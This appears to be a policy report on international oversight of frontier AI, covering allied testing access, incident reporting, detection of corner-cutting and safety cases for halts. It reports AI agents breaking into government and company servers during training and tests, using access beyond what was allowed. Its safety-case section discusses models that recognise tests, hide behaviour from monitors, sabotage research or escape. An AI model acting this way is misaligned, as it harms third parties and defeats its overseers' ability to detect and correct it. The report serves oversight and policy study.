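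The British government argues that these risks "do not stop at national borders". Parallel testing would give British banks and hospitals the same early warning as American ones. It would also bring in a stronger team. UK AISI has had £360 million of government money, while the American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British annual budget. The American centre's budget understates what the United States can do, because the National Security Agency and other agencies also take part in the review. In November, N+ carried an Associated Press story that the centre had no permanent head and that a White House office had asked the centre to report to it informally. Some critics feared that officials might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry.

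The best reason for parallel testing in a coalition is that it provides a second opinion. If only the host state's agencies have examined a model, the other members have to accept those agencies' judgement of a danger they all share.

### What other members can demand

The European AI Office has the strongest powers. It can require a developer to hand over documents. If the documents are not enough, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. For this it can demand access to the model through the developer's interface, or access to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The office can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

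| Member | Can it compel a test? | What its testers rely on |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for models on its market | The AI Act |
| South Korea | Not directly; it can demand risk-assessment results and investigate suspected violations | The AI Basic Act and cooperation from developers |
| Japan | No | Voluntary cooperation, which its AI law encourages |
| Canada | No | Voluntary cooperation |
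| United Kingdom | No | Voluntary agreements |
| United States | No | Voluntary agreements and the June order |

Even the EU's powers depend largely on a model being on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the AI Office probably had no basis for demanding access to it. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it did not have 5.1 either. If the Commission demanded a model that the US government had forbidden foreigners to use, the developer would have to defy one of them or leave the European market.

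An institute in a state without its own frontier developers therefore sees only what the host state allows. British ministers have looked for partners in the same position. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Such work can spread British expertise, but it can't provide access to American models.

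The host has incomplete control because developers and American agencies also benefit from UK AISI's work. Narayan's apparent success within three weeks suggests that Britain has some bargaining power. However, he was asking to test models, and asking Washington to halt one would be much harder.

### Possible remedies

A treaty could give every member's institute a right to test frontier models at set stages, with a minimum amount of time and a standing export licence. The host would almost certainly want an exception for national security, and the June order shows how broadly it might use one. A stricter treaty could let the host test first but forbid the launch until allied institutes had had access to the model for, say, fifteen days. Delaying allied access would then also delay the host's launch, which is probably why the host would resist the clause.

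Members could also place staff in one another's institutes. A British scientist working at the American centre could see a model at the same time as her US colleagues, and the host could supervise how she used it. But the June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so without an exemption she would have lost access that evening too. Britain's plan for a San Francisco office, reported in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, has the same weakness. Testing in the United States makes theft less likely, but the host still controls who gets access, and perhaps what the testers may send home.

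A state could make testing a condition of sale, as the EU partly does, but that would not cover a model its developer never sells there. Britain also hopes to gain leverage by making things that others need. The minister in the Lords debate described a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware in those terms, but it will take years to produce that leverage. Another speaker, Lord Tarassenko, proposed training a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Its testers would have complete access, but the model would almost certainly be well behind the frontier.

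An institute needs no permission to test models whose weights are public. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the recent Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. British scientists can study these Chinese models without consent, but they need it to examine the newest model from the United States, their ally, before release. Scientists can learn what kinds of danger to look for by testing public models, but not whether a particular American model should be halted.

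American law may soon change. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. Such a law would make American agencies' access to models more dependable, but it would help allied institutes only if Congress also let those agencies share the models, or at least the full test results, with them.

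## Reporting AI incidents between member states

A state that cannot test an ally's model can still learn about its dangers if someone reports what goes wrong. Reports also cover events that tests miss, since a model may misbehave during training or in a situation no tester thought to simulate. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government server, and Australia learned of it almost three months later from an email to a public inbox.

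### How a warning should travel

The developer first has to notice the incident, which requires full records of what its models do and people or programs that check those records promptly. A developer that reads its records only after a complaint will find most incidents late and miss some.

The developer then has to classify the incident. If an agent enters a stranger's server, the cause might be a software bug, a cyberattack or misalignment, and the report goes to different people depending on the label. Engineers usually want to understand an event before they classify it, which takes time. The developer also has a motive to pick the mildest label, because a serious one could lead to a halt.

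Next, the developer tells its own government. The developer needs a deadline for reporting, and the government needs an office that reads reports at any hour, with staff who understand them. The government must then decide whether to tell its allies, and it may hesitate if the report reveals a new capability or embarrasses a national company. Governments would have less room to hesitate if the members agreed on a list of incidents that each must pass on.

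Finally, the allies can respond by repairing affected systems, searching their own records for the same behaviour, and asking for a halt if the danger is serious enough. They need technical detail and a prior agreement on who leads the response.

### The Medicare breach

The OpenAI model was experimental, meant only for internal use, and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. One of its training tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands on the statistics server of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the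 model reached anyone's medical records.

This happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia. The table uses Australian dates, most of which come from documents released to the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The date for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based largely on press reports.

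| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 1 day |
| First reading to notice to the Signals Directorate | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Signals Directorate to Prime Minister's office | 15 to about 19 September | 4 days |
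| Prime Minister's office to public announcement | about 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

The whole process took 97 days, and more than half of that time passed before OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. Discovery took at most 54 days, since the company had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have found it slightly earlier. It found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of past runs after its agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July.

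The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew that a government server had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on it, and Australia still didn't know. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it too.

OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. Accuracy is a reasonable aim, but waiting didn't make the account accurate. The September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the apology OpenAI published on 28 September, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

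OpenAI's email described the incident as a "security vulnerability", which partly explains what went wrong next. OpenAI sent it to the address where members of the public report such flaws, an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked once a day. Staff spent the next working days confirming the flaw, as they would have done with any tip from the public, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the obvious contact for allied testers, learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Australia could hardly have begun asking the other institutes before then whether they had seen the same model do anything similar.

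Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Asked why the company had not contacted ministers directly, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, which was "not good enough". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, he added that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", and that it was reviewing its tests back to November 2025.

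Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, as a result, OpenAI had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours the week before. If the 48 hours ran from the hack itself, this is much faster than the earlier 83 days, and most of the improvement must have come from faster detection.

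At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. Australia has to take this largely on trust, because the records are in the United States and belong to the company.

### One supplier, several developers

Some incidents begin with a supplier that serves several developers. The security firm Irregular tests AI models' hacking skills for a number of companies. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during such tests. The models had been told they were offline, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the test machines connected to the internet. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service after Irregular made a configuration error. Irregular's spokesperson called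 it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to the Reuters article *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026).

The earliest Anthropic incident dates from April. According to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Reporting by victims therefore could not replace reporting by the developer. Neither developer could see the whole pattern, but Irregular could, because it knew which clients had used the faulty set-up. Martin (2026) writes in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm declined to give details when a journalist asked whether others were affected.

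In a coalition, these clients could be in different member states. If each developer reported only to its own government, each government might conclude that it was dealing with one careless test. Requiring suppliers to warn all their clients and every affected member state at once would close this gap, but the requirement would have to override the confidentiality clauses that testing firms normally sign.

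How an incident is labelled matters here too. Martin counts an OpenAI incident among those linked to Irregular's tests, but Pardesi and Dey distinguish OpenAI's case, in which the agent found an unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet. Preventing that requires a different fix from correcting a configuration error that leaves access open. Even where a configuration error left access open, the models behaved differently. One Claude model took a real company for a fictional target and entered its database, while another stopped when it recognised that its target was real. A report that recorded only "configuration error" would omit this behaviour, which is what an official worried about alignment most needs to know.

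### Duties and deadlines

The European Union, California and New York all set deadlines for reporting incidents, but their rules differ in what they cover. The last column of the table shows when a report on the Medicare breach would have been due if each rule had applied and OpenAI had learned of the breach on 12 August.

| Rule | Deadline after the developer becomes aware | Who receives the report | Medicare report due |
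|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 17 August |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | 27 August |
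| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Office in the financial services department | 15 August |
| US task force statement, October 2026 | "Immediately" | US government | No fixed date |

OpenAI probably had no duty to meet any of the three deadlines, though it would have missed them all by at least two weeks. California requires a report on a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Reading files on a statistics server doesn't appear to qualify. New York's definition is close to California's, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference. The European category of serious cyber breaches fits better, but the model was not on the European market and the server was in Australia.

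Every deadline also starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so none would have shortened the first 54 days. A developer that checks its records less often also has longer before it must report. A coalition that wanted early warnings would need to require developers to monitor for incidents as well as report them.

The European code handles uncertainty best because it asks for a short initial report, updates while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report. This lets a developer give notice before it knows exactly what happened and later correct mistakes like OpenAI's about the credentials.

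The American requirement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump created on 4 October. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public department form, 19 of them in August. The company had discovered this and other incidents in late September. On 9 October the task force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which sets no deadline in hours and names no penalty.

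It is doubtful that this is a legal duty. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build the system through which companies will report. Two days after the meeting, the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days to settle its approach, which gives it until 12 February 2027 if counted from the October meeting.

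None of these rules requires anyone to notify an allied state outside the regime. The EU comes closest, because a report to the AI Office can reach authorities in several member countries. California lets its officials pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments as recipients. The US task force told Anthropic to be open with the "entities involved", which could include a foreign agency whose server a model had entered. That would help a victim such as Services Australia, but not an ally when a model has evaded its developer's monitoring without harming any outsider. Such an incident could matter more to a decision about a halt.

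Australia may add its own reporting rule. Its government announced a rapid review of AI companies' reporting obligations, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, and Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. Such a law could require American companies to report incidents that affect Australia, but it would be hard to enforce if only the developer held the evidence.

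### Channels among allies

The most secure channel that allies could use is Five Eyes, the existing intelligence partnership of the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Its members have secure networks, cleared staff and decades of practice in handling one another's secrets, so a government could send a warning through it without fear that details of an unrepaired flaw would leak. The Cabinet Office says that the United Kingdom and Canada, in their renewed partnership of October 2026, agreed to improve information sharing on AI security, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

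Reporting incidents through Five Eyes would reach only some members of a wider coalition. Four of the nine founders in MacAskill's proposed joint project (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) are outside Five Eyes. Secrecy can also keep a warning from people who could use it, such as a scientist without the right clearance or a hospital running the same software. The British and Canadian text sets no deadline and doesn't define which incidents the two governments must share.

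The early-warning commitment in the Paris Declaration is broader and looser. In the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents. They want timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents and about "precursor signals" of serious harm. Those signals could include a model disabling its monitoring without doing any damage, which most current definitions would not cover. But the declaration sets up no channel for such warnings, and neither the United States nor Australia signed it, so even if a channel had existed, it might not have connected the two governments in the Medicare case.

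In September, Washington and Beijing discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but it was not operating by mid-November, according to VOA. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but no launch of the channel had become public by early December.

A government might object to automatic notice because each additional recipient could leak a flaw before anyone repairs it. Frequent reports of trivial events could also make serious ones easier to miss. Members could reduce both problems by separating the alert from the technical evidence. Every member would quickly receive the model's name, the kind of behaviour and a provisional severity rating, while only the victim and a small technical group would receive the method of attack. Under this rule, OpenAI could have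 alerted Australia on 12 August, and Services Australia could have taken the server offline 29 days before the email arrived.

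## Cutting corners inside the coalition, and how it can be caught

Cutting corners means doing less safety work than the coalition's rules require, whether or not harm follows. Companies do this, and the governments that are supposed to catch them can too. Reporting rules help only after something has gone wrong. If a company halves its testing and gets lucky, it has no incident to report, and nobody outside learns about the missing tests.

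### How companies cut corners

The simplest way to cut corners is to shorten the tests. A tester with one week instead of eight makes fewer attempts and drops the slow experiments, but the final report can still have an entry under every heading. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is probably true, but automated tests find only the dangers their writers thought of.

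A company can also use a model internally before the required checks, perhaps by describing a rollout to two thousand users as a trial. When seven outside experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI had disclosed how its external tests related to internal use. It had completed those tests only after a period of broad internal use. The other eight may have done better or worse. If regulators punish only what companies disclose, those eight have a good reason not to disclose.

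A company can cut corners by rewriting its safety policy instead of breaking it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. Without one, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a retreat on safety.

Reinterpreting the policy is a subtler way to cut corners. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case from February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cyber risk in its framework. The framework called for safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, which would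 breach California's law.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The watchdog could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model.

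Finally, a company can look for an easier regulator. In a letter about California's rules, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU code of practice or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Accepting the European code would avoid duplicate work without lowering the standard much. But federal agreements are voluntary, and a company could choose whichever route had weaker requirements. A year later, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wanted the California law it had lobbied against to go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's head start by hindering competitors.

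### How governments cut corners

Belfield warns of a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by leaving their data centres unregulated. Other countries would share the danger and lose some of the business. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states whose oversight met an international agency's standards. He expects this to work because the best chips go out of date within months or a few years, so a haven could not rely on a stockpile. He also expects resentment, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that had no effective frontier regulation when he wrote.

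Belfield is thinking of countries outside the agreement. A member could do the same thing more quietly by passing the same law as its partners and then hiring too few people to enforce it. It would look compliant and keep its access to chips.

A government can also declare a model a defence project. The EU AI Act and California's law both already allow this to some extent. An exemption on these grounds may be justified, since a state has good reasons to hide a system that finds flaws in enemy networks, but the secrecy also stops other members from checking whether the system needs the exemption.

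The most serious case is a secret national programme. A state in a joint project might keep its own team at home as insurance, particularly if another member holds most of the votes. In the racing models, a hidden team is one more competitor. If the other members found out about it, they would have a reason to start their own programmes too.

### When cheating pays

Suppose that a developer gains G by cutting a corner, that the chance of detection and punishment is p, and that punishment would cost it L. Cheating pays, on average, when

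G > p × L.

The following figures are illustrative. A company with a turnover of $50 billion can gain $2 billion by skipping a safety test and launching early. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, so the company would still be $500 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. If getting caught cost it $10 billion, cheating would stop being profitable once the chance of detection exceeded 20%. A ban on sales for ten or eleven weeks would cost a company of this size about $10 billion in revenue.

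The probability p depends on three steps: somebody has to notice the breach, an authority has to prove it, and that authority has to be willing to act. If each step has an even chance, p is only 12.5%, and even the $10 billion penalty fails to deter because the expected loss is just $1.25 billion.

A coalition could also take back the gain by making the company withdraw the model. If this wiped out $1.8 billion of the $2 billion gain, the total loss, including the ordinary $1.5 billion fine, would be $3.3 billion. Cheating would then be unprofitable if the chance of detection exceeded about 61%. That is still a demanding standard, but the fine alone would not deter cheating even if detection were certain.

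The formula assumes that people weigh money and know that they are cheating. An executive who thinks the first company to build AGI will dominate every market may put G in the trillions, in which case no fine would be large enough to deter them. Others believe their model is safe and consider the skipped test a formality. Penalties have little effect on someone who doesn't think they apply, so clear rules matter as well as large fines.

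### Whether companies have kept their promises

The best-documented test of voluntary promises began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Belfield writes that the first sixteen had to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which took place in February 2025.

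Ten months after that summit, twelve of the twenty companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twenty had promised to halt development in extreme cases, but METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found conditions for halting in only eight of the twelve policies. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that four of those eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

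At least half of the companies without a framework were based outside China. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, along with France's Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral, which is building computing infrastructure for Europe's own frontier effort, still had no framework in mid-2026.

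A published framework can still be weak. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, so known methods could have made up much of the shortfall. Many of the promises would be hard to check later because they use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

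These scores rate what companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute also looks at conduct, and it gave no company more than a C+ in 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported a similar verdict from the institute's previous edition. The institute has to assume that official company reports are truthful because it cannot verify them, so a company that lied convincingly would get a better grade. This makes its method generous in one respect, although companies might expect harsh grades from a group that campaigns for stronger AI safety.

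*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had complied unevenly with earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on measures that show where content came from, such as watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights from theft. This is roughly what one would expect if companies put more effort into what outsiders can check, since a watermark is easier to check than a company's internal security. The weak protection of weights is a concern for a coalition, whose members have to keep the weights from rivals.

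### Rules that governments have loosened

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and that simpler rules would help European businesses compete.

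The Omnibus left in place the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so it changes less for frontier AI than it might seem. It shows that Europe will delay safety rules under economic pressure, but Europe hasn't yet delayed the rules most relevant to a halt.

The US federal government, by contrast, stopped requiring frontier developers to report their largest training runs when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. He argued that the order held back American innovation.

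His administration has had less success with the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially new ones, and weaken the United States in its race with rivals. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order removed no duties in California or New York, though it may have made other states more hesitant to legislate.

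California had already softened its bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments for models in internal use, and the summaries they send the state are confidential. Contractors lost the whistleblower protection they had in the earlier text.

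Not all of this is cheating. A legislature that openly postpones a duty until the standards exist is doing its job, since a rule that nobody can follow doesn't protect anyone. But the delay causes the same problem for other coalition members as cheating would, because their developers now work under stricter rules than competitors in the jurisdiction that postponed the duty. Because the delay is open, the other members at least know what changed and can object.

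### Ways to detect it

**Audits** work best at catching cut corners that leave records. An auditor can compare the tests a company promised with the logs of those it ran, or the date of an approval with the date staff first used the model. This could expose a shortened test or an early internal launch, but not anything that went unrecorded. If a company's promise was vague, the auditor has no breach to report. Independence is another problem. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their external testers. Both problems would shrink if the coalition paid the auditors and let them choose which records to examine.

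**Whistleblowers** can reveal things that are never logged, such as a manager's instruction to finish testing by Friday. The Financial Times story about shorter tests came from people with such knowledge. But an employee has to recognise the breach, believe that reporting it will make a difference, and accept the risk to her career. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company. California removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, even though outside firms such as Irregular run some of the most dangerous tests. In a secret state programme, an employee who warned an ally would probably be committing a crime.

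**Monitoring of computing use** can reveal a large training run even if nobody admits to it. Belfield proposes a registry that records each advanced chip and its owner from factory to disposal, with random checks. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. An inspector can also verify roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which takes longer from farther away.

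These checks find missing chips more easily than misused ones. As a rough estimate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 29,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip model, for around 100 days and draw some 40 megawatts. That would show up clearly on the electricity bill of a supposedly empty warehouse, but it would be only about 4% of the load at a campus like the 960-megawatt Amazon site that Belfield uses as an illustration. Monitoring also reveals little about shortened tests, which use hardly any computing power, or about internal use, which resembles ordinary work for customers.

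*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how much monitoring might be needed between states that don't trust each other. Its draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a halt to advanced AI development. The treaty bans groups of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and their first task would be to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. That distinction is becoming less useful because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use. To detect research that improves AI with little extra computing power, the treaty relies instead on interviews and whistleblowers.

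**Inspections** combine several of these methods. Inspectors can count chips, check them for tampering, read logs and question staff separately. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects a hidden site. Inspectors miss what happens between visits, and a company with a week's notice can hide evidence. Governments may also take years to agree on access. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, and that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He suggests limiting data-centre visits to randomly chosen racks of chips. This would protect secrets, but inspectors could confirm only that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

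### Who would punish the largest member

Chip denial is a serious threat to a small member that depends on imports. It is much harder to use against the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and designs most of the leading chips.

America's allies could penalize it by withholding chips or the equipment to make them. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. Belfield thinks that allies whom Washington shut out of a project could threaten to pool these resources in a project of their own. But he calls this a second-best option and doubts that the East Asian states could replace American military protection. Withholding new machines would also be a slow penalty, because it would not stop chips already running an unapproved model, and it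 would hold back the whole coalition relative to China.

The formula therefore has to include the chance that the allies would follow through. Suppose, again for illustration, that they would detect a breach 80% of the time and could impose a loss of $50 billion, but that Washington sees only a 5% chance that they would impose it. The expected loss is $2 billion. Better inspections could raise it to at most $2.5 billion, while a 50% chance of punishment would raise it to $20 billion, so the allies' willingness to punish the largest member matters far more than their ability to detect a breach.

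Smaller penalties are more credible. Allies could publish what they found, refuse to recognise American test results, bar the model from their markets or withdraw their scientists from joint work. They could also agree in advance that a breach would trigger these steps without a new vote, although the United States would have to accept such a clause when it joined. None of these measures would do much harm to a determined government, but several would hurt the company involved.

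American officials, above all those who enforce the California and New York laws, are best placed to punish an American company. The allies therefore have a stake in whether those state laws survive, though they have no vote on it. If Congress overrode the laws and put nothing binding in their place, the coalition would lose the only frontier safety duties that American courts can enforce. The state laws would probably not cover a secret federal programme in any case, and the allies would have to hope that Congress or an American whistleblower exposed it.

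## The evidence of alignment on which a halt would be decided

Even if a coalition catches every skipped test, it still has to decide what the completed tests prove. It could use the safety case, a structured argument that Belfield would require before a large training run.

### How a safety case works

A safety case has three parts. The claim states what is safe, in what setting and for how long. The evidence includes test results, logs and reviews of the training data. The argument connects the two by setting out the premises that must hold for the claim to be true, and the evidence for each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as applying to a system in a given context, so a case for a model that answers customers' questions doesn't cover a model that runs its developer's computers.

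A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) says a US government programme should never pass a checkpoint without one. She also thinks watertight safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible by the time developers can train them. If she is right on both points, pauses are likely.

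*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that a model is safe into four types. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Inability is the simplest argument to defend, but developers are becoming less able to use it. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, at its "Critical" level for hacking, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A safety case for such a model has to rest mainly on control and trustworthiness.

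### A worked example

Suppose the company in the earlier hypothetical case had needed a safety case before it gave its new model to two thousand engineers. The model will be able to change code and start experiments on the systems that train its successor. The company claims that over three months of this use, the chance of serious sabotage or an escape is below 1 in 1,000. It offers four premises, with made-up figures:

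| Premise | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attempt serious harm | It behaved well in thousands of test tasks | 4% chance of an attempt |
| Monitors would notice an attempt | They caught 90% of staged attempts | 10% chance of missing it |
| Backups and access limits would contain an attempt that the monitors missed | Staff practised recovering from one | 20% chance of failure |
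| The model behaves at work as it does in tests | The test tasks came from real engineering jobs | Assumed |

Multiplying the three estimates gives a risk of 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, which is within the limit.

The last premise is the weakest, and the first two estimates depend on it. A model that can tell a test from real work might behave well in the test and hide what it does elsewhere. The probability of an attempt would then be higher than 4%, and real attempts would be harder to notice than the staged ones. If the monitors missed half of the real attempts, the risk would rise to 1 in 250 even with the other figures unchanged. Another ten thousand tests of the same kind would not help, because the model might recognise those too.

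*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) covers a similar step, in which an AI agent doing research inside an AI company might sabotage that research by producing false results. The developers would train the agent to be honest by having a second AI system point out flaws in its answers, and would keep training it during use. The safety case assumes that the setting can tolerate some errors. That seems reasonable for false results, since staff can repeat an important experiment. It would not hold for an agent that could copy the company's model weights, because a single theft might be irreversible.

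### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, two months after it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for applying this approach to its own work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

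The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Staff would repair training tasks that reward cheating. They would also track how often a model recognises a test and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would keep the model in isolated systems and store unalterable records of its actions. If no one acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

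卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the review. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report with a separate view of the risk, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

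Everyone with a veto is a senior employee of the company that wants to finish the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well. He also wants a harmful attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. This would improve the evidence, because a developer that counts only successful attempts will underestimate how often its model attempts harm.

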